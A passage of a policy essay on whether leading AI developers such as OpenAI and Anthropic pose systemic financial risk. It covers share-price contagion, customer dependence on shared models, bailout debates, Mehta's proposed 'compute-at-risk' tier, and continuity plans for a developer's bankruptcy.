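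Daleep Singh, an economist at the asset manager PGIM, thinks the first kind of failure could turn into the second. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, he argues that other technology companies are rushing to buy chips because they fear being left behind. If OpenAI stumbled, that fear would disappear, and perhaps half of the investment lifting American growth would stop. The chips securing lenders' loans would then lose value. This is plausible, but it assumes that buyers would treat OpenAI's failure as bad news about AI in general. Google or Anthropic might instead buy more chips to win OpenAI's customers.

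### What the share-price falls showed

A fall in AI shares can harm people who have never lent to an AI company. Myers West notes that about 60 percent of Americans own shares, and that seven large technology companies make up about a third of the stock market. She cites an estimate that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth, $3 trillion more than the financial crisis did. She calculates that a loss of $1 trillion would reduce consumer spending by about $35 billion. At that rate, a $20 trillion loss would reduce it by $700 billion, a little over 2 percent of American GDP, which would probably cause a recession even if no bank failed.

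Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, a partial test of whether such losses spread to other markets. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds made the falls worse by cutting their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets was limited. Prices partly recovered the following week.

This was only a partial test because share prices fell but no large developer defaulted. Companies don't have to repay shareholders, so a fall in the share price makes shareholders poorer but doesn't by itself put the company in default. The Bank of England warned that in a more severe shock, investors might have to sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares.

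Anthropic listed its shares during the same weeks. The sale on 19 November was worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price of $83 within a week and stood about 45 percent above it on 4 December. Based on its $1.75 trillion value at the end of the first day, the company's value rose from less than $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion. A swing that large in a fortnight would probably frighten a bank's depositors, but Anthropic does not take deposits.

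The listing makes an early bankruptcy less likely to the extent that the proceeds went to Anthropic and not to earlier shareholders. But pension funds and small investors can now own the shares directly, so a later failure would hurt more people.

Investors have become more worried about AI. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87 percent of 23 market contacts named AI among the main threats to financial stability, up from 50 percent of 20 contacts in the spring. The samples are small, so the survey is better evidence of a change in mood than of the size of the danger.

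### How far users depend on a few models

There is much less evidence on the operational side. In an official survey, third-party AI made up 53 percent of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms. To judge systemic importance, a regulator would also need to know how many of those systems use the same model and how long each firm would take to replace it.

An AI model can be technically easy to replace, because a customer can start sending the same text to another company's computers within hours. Checking the new model's answers can take longer. A bank that uses a model to draft emails could switch the same day, but one that uses it to assess loans might need weeks to make sure that the new model doesn't reject sound borrowers.

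The effects of even a short outage can outlast it. An insurer that receives 50,000 claims a day and processes them with a model might manage only 5,000 a day by hand. After three days without the model, it would have 135,000 claims waiting. If the restored system could process 60,000 a day, the insurer would need about two more weeks to catch up.

The cloud failures of October 2025 and November 2026 disrupted banks, hospitals and public services, but neither set off a financial crisis. They are imperfect evidence about what would happen if an AI model failed, because most customers could still wait or do some work by hand. As companies replace staff with AI, they will have fewer people who can do the work by hand.

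The US government unintentionally ran a closer test in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which is much easier than moving to a new supplier. Even so, regulators could ask the affected customers how long they needed to adapt and which tasks they had to stop.

A second supplier protects a customer only if the two suppliers don't fail together. Suppose two suppliers' models are each unavailable on 1 percent of days. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable on the same day about once in 27 years. If half of each model's failures come from outages at a cloud company they share, both are unavailable on nearly two days a year. The Bank of England has warned the financial system against relying too much on a single cloud provider, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026).

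Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can reduce this dependence. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the model after the developer goes bankrupt. However, the Bank of England worries that criminals can remove the safeguards from such models, so wider use would increase the risk of misuse.

Backup systems don't help with a fault in a shared model, because the model keeps running and its users may not notice anything wrong. For example, 100 banks might each face a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in their lending model in any year. If each bank has its own model and the faults are independent, one bank a year is affected on average, and the chance that ten or more are affected in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all use one model, the average is still one bank a year, but all 100 make the same mistake in the same year once a century on average.

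Using models from different developers may help less than it seems to, because the models could fail in similar ways. Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists links that could cause this, including overlapping training data, the same cloud suppliers, the same safety tests and staff who move between companies. Mehta wants a government body to watch for signs of such links, such as the same trick getting past the safeguards of two companies' models within a short period. Mehta admits that the necessary measurements don't exist yet, and that banking needed decades of regulatory reporting before supervisors could measure how banks were connected.

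### The dispute over a rescue

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview with The Wall Street Journal that the government could provide a "backstop" for investment in AI, meaning a guarantee under which taxpayers would cover some of the losses. Friar and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon withdrew the idea, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. Altman wrote that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail", and that other companies would serve its customers.

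OpenAI could gain from seeming too big to fail even if nobody ever rescued it. Anton Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that this impression would reassure investors who are wary of funding a risky data centre and make politicians reluctant to withdraw support from the industry. On this view, Friar's remark damaged the company because it forced the White House to rule out a rescue publicly.

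A firm is too big to fail only if its failure would do great damage and a government would prevent it. The dispute mixes up these two conditions. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that in an OpenAI crisis "this whole interlocking structure just freezes solid". Singh also expected the damage to spread, but said OpenAI wasn't too big to fail, because the government would not step in.

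In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. He was speaking about the whole industry, and the argument that rivals would replace a failed company is much less convincing at that scale. *Beyond Valuations*, by economists at the same bank, says that the financial risks go beyond overpriced shares and may include long-term changes in the economy's structure.

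Myers West told senators that a bailout of the AI industry had "arguably already begun". Her examples include a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, which will power Microsoft's data centres, and federal land for new data centres. These are subsidies to companies that can pay their debts, so "bailout" is too strong a word. But they give the government more to lose if the industry fails, which could make a real rescue more likely.

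By contrast, the economist Gary Smith has argued that OpenAI's failure would not bankrupt any of its creditors. His argument is convincing for Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but less so for smaller companies that borrowed to build for one tenant, such as the company in the earlier example.

Leicht gives three more reasons to doubt that OpenAI would be rescued. First, governments usually save companies that have many workers in politically important places, such as the carmakers in 2008 and 2009, or that they need for defence, such as Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs comparatively few people. Second, much of the promised spending is for data centres that nobody has built yet, and other companies could use the finished ones. Third, AI is unpopular with voters, so a rescue would be too. But Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without much of the industry failing as well.

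Altman's claim that rivals could serve OpenAI's customers has come to look stronger since November 2025, because Anthropic has grown very quickly and raised a great deal of money. The November sell-off weakens the claim that a fall in share prices alone would spread panic to other markets. Smith's argument looks weaker, because companies have since borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars more and some of the riskiest debt is hard to trace.

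Sacks's refusal has also become harder to rely on. In June 2026 the government directly decided which models Anthropic could sell, so it evidently sees the leading developers as important to national security. It might therefore want to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring one, much as it wanted to keep Lockheed building aircraft.

On the present evidence, one developer's bankruptcy would probably not be systemic if its rivals were healthy and could take its customers, but an industry-wide collapse in demand could be. In that case, the government would have more reason to support bond markets and lenders than to save any particular developer.

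### What carries over from banking

A bank can fail in a day because its depositors can withdraw their money at any time. AI developers have no deposits. When a customer leaves, the developer loses future revenue, and shareholders can't demand their money back. A failing developer would therefore usually have weeks or months to find a buyer.

That time could still run out quickly for a developer that spends more than it earns. One that spends $4 billion a month, earns $2.5 billion and has $15 billion in cash can last ten months without new investment. If customers started to leave and its monthly revenue fell to $1 billion, it would last five. A supervisor could learn more from how long the developer's cash would last than from its market value, which investors may keep high until shortly before they stop investing.

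The comparison with banking works better for other ways that trouble spreads. Lenders to data centres own similar assets, just as community banks make similar loans, so a forced sale by one can lower the value of what the others hold. Many customers also depend on a few suppliers, as they do in payments and cloud computing. Lenders who expect AI companies to be rescued will take more risk with them, as they do with banks.

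Mehta points out four flaws in the analogy between AI developers and banks. An auditor can check a bank's assets against its debts, but there is no similar way to check a model's abilities. Those abilities can change within weeks, while credit booms take years. A bank's trading partners continually adjust their prices as the bank's risk changes, but AI developers face no such check. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of cash, but no institution can undo the harm from a dangerous model that has spread.

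Anthropic's listing has partly changed the third of these, since investors now price the company every trading day. But that price reflects expected profits, so it would hardly move if a model harmed other people without costing Anthropic much.

### A tier for systemically important AI institutions

FSOC has started to follow AI but has not proposed to supervise any developer. The U.S. Treasury reports that the Council heard about the implications of AI investment at its March 2026 meeting, and in July about the work of its AI Working Group and four roundtables with companies. The roundtables were meant to keep the financial system strong as technology changes. The 85 percent test would prevent the Council from designating an AI developer even if it concluded that the developer was systemically important.

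Mehta proposes a new tier, the "Systemically Important AI Institution", modelled on the rules for global banks. A developer would qualify if its failure or a security breach would have serious consequences for the AI industry and the systems built on it. The three criteria are the capabilities of its models, how much computing power it controls and how deeply its products are integrated into other systems. Mehta sets no numerical threshold. These developers would have to meet stricter safety requirements based on the whole company's size and reach, not only on one model.

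Mehta also proposes a score for each model, called "effective compute-at-risk". It estimates how much damage the model could do if it behaved in ways its developer did not intend:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that can't act by itself to 1 for the most independent model in the industry. R is its reach compared with the most widely used model, also from 0 to 1.

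In Mehta's example, a developer has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only internally. The model can use many tools and work for long periods, so its autonomy is 0.70. About 400 researchers use it, but it also writes code that other company systems rely on, so its reach is 0.15. The score is 3.15 × 10^25.

Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these higher values. The resulting score of about 6.4 × 10^25 puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. With fuller disclosure, the model might have stayed below that threshold. Using the higher values is clever because a developer that hides information has to accept stricter rules.

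The model also fails two other tests. Testers have spent 1,680 hours looking for dangerous behaviour, but Mehta discounts work by the developer's own staff and by outsiders with limited access, which leaves 588 hours, short of the minimum of 1,000. The model scores 0.62 for behaving safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer would have to isolate the model further from outside networks, stop it from writing code for other systems until an independent audit, and wait before giving it more users or tools.

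The score suits Mehta's purpose of controlling powerful models inside the companies that build them, but it would be a poor measure of economic dependence. Since A and R can't exceed 1, the score is never higher than the training compute. A lending model trained with 10^24 operations would score at most a fiftieth of the strictest tier's threshold, even if every bank in the country used it.

A regulator concerned about dependence would need a different score, based on how many essential services use a model and how long they would take to replace it. A developer could then qualify for the tier either because its models are dangerous or because many people rely on them, with different duties in each case. Averaging the danger and dependence scores would repeat the problem with the G-SIB score, in which dominance in payments alone can't make a firm systemically important.

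### Planning for a failure

Large banks have closure plans, or "living wills". Mehta's equivalent for AI is a plan for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Preparing such a plan would also uncover systems whose dependence on the model had gone unnoticed.

A plan for an AI developer's bankruptcy should aim to keep the model running until customers can move to another provider. Whether that is possible depends on the cost of serving them. Suppose a developer earns $2.5 billion a month, but spends $1 billion on running its models for customers and $3 billion on research and training, so it loses $1.5 billion a month. If an administrator stopped the research and training, the rest of the business would make a monthly profit of $1.5 billion, and the service could continue for as long as customers needed it.

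If serving customers costs $3 billion a month, the administrator loses $500 million a month even after stopping all research, and a three-month transition would need $1.5 billion in funding. Myers West believes that AI companies currently sell their models below cost, which would make this second scenario the more realistic one. A regulator could find out by requiring large developers to report the cost of serving customers separately from research costs.

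The developer could then hold enough cash in a protected account to cover the shortfall. Its cloud suppliers could agree in advance to keep running the models for a fixed period if somebody pays them. Without such an agreement, an unpaid supplier might switch the computers off or rent them to a rival. Customers that run essential services would also have to test a second model regularly, because the plan would fail if it allowed three months for a switch that took a year.

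Someone must also decide who may buy the model. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the administrator sells assets for the best price. The highest bidder for an advanced model might be a company with poor security or a buyer that the government considers hostile. The plan should set conditions that a buyer must meet and provide for paying the staff who guard the model until the sale is complete.

None of this requires proof that a developer is already systemic. A continuity plan is cheap compared with capital requirements, and preparing one would provide the missing information about who depends on which model.

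### Promising not to rescue

Some critics want the government to rule out a rescue in advance. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, an Open Markets Institute report, Matthew Sherer sees signs of a speculative bubble in AI and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist technology companies' demands for help if the market collapses. If lenders believed the government would refuse a rescue, they would charge risky AI companies more, and some of the weakest projects would never begin.

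It is hard to convince lenders that a government will let a firm fail, because the government can sincerely promise not to help and then change its mind when a collapse threatens millions of jobs. In 2023, American authorities protected even Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors.

A legal ban on bailouts would be stronger than a promise but could still leave gaps. Since 2010 the law has barred the Fed from setting up emergency lending for a single failing company, but the Fed can still support a whole market, as it did for corporate bonds in 2020. A similar programme in an AI bust would help the companies that had borrowed to build data centres, and their lenders, without singling out any AI developer.

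Congress could forbid support for shareholders and require lenders to take losses before any public money is spent. It could still allow the government to pay for continued service for a short period, so that a hospital wouldn't lose its software because an AI company had borrowed too much. Lenders would have more reason to believe the government would enforce these rules, since it could do so without cutting off the people who depend on the service.
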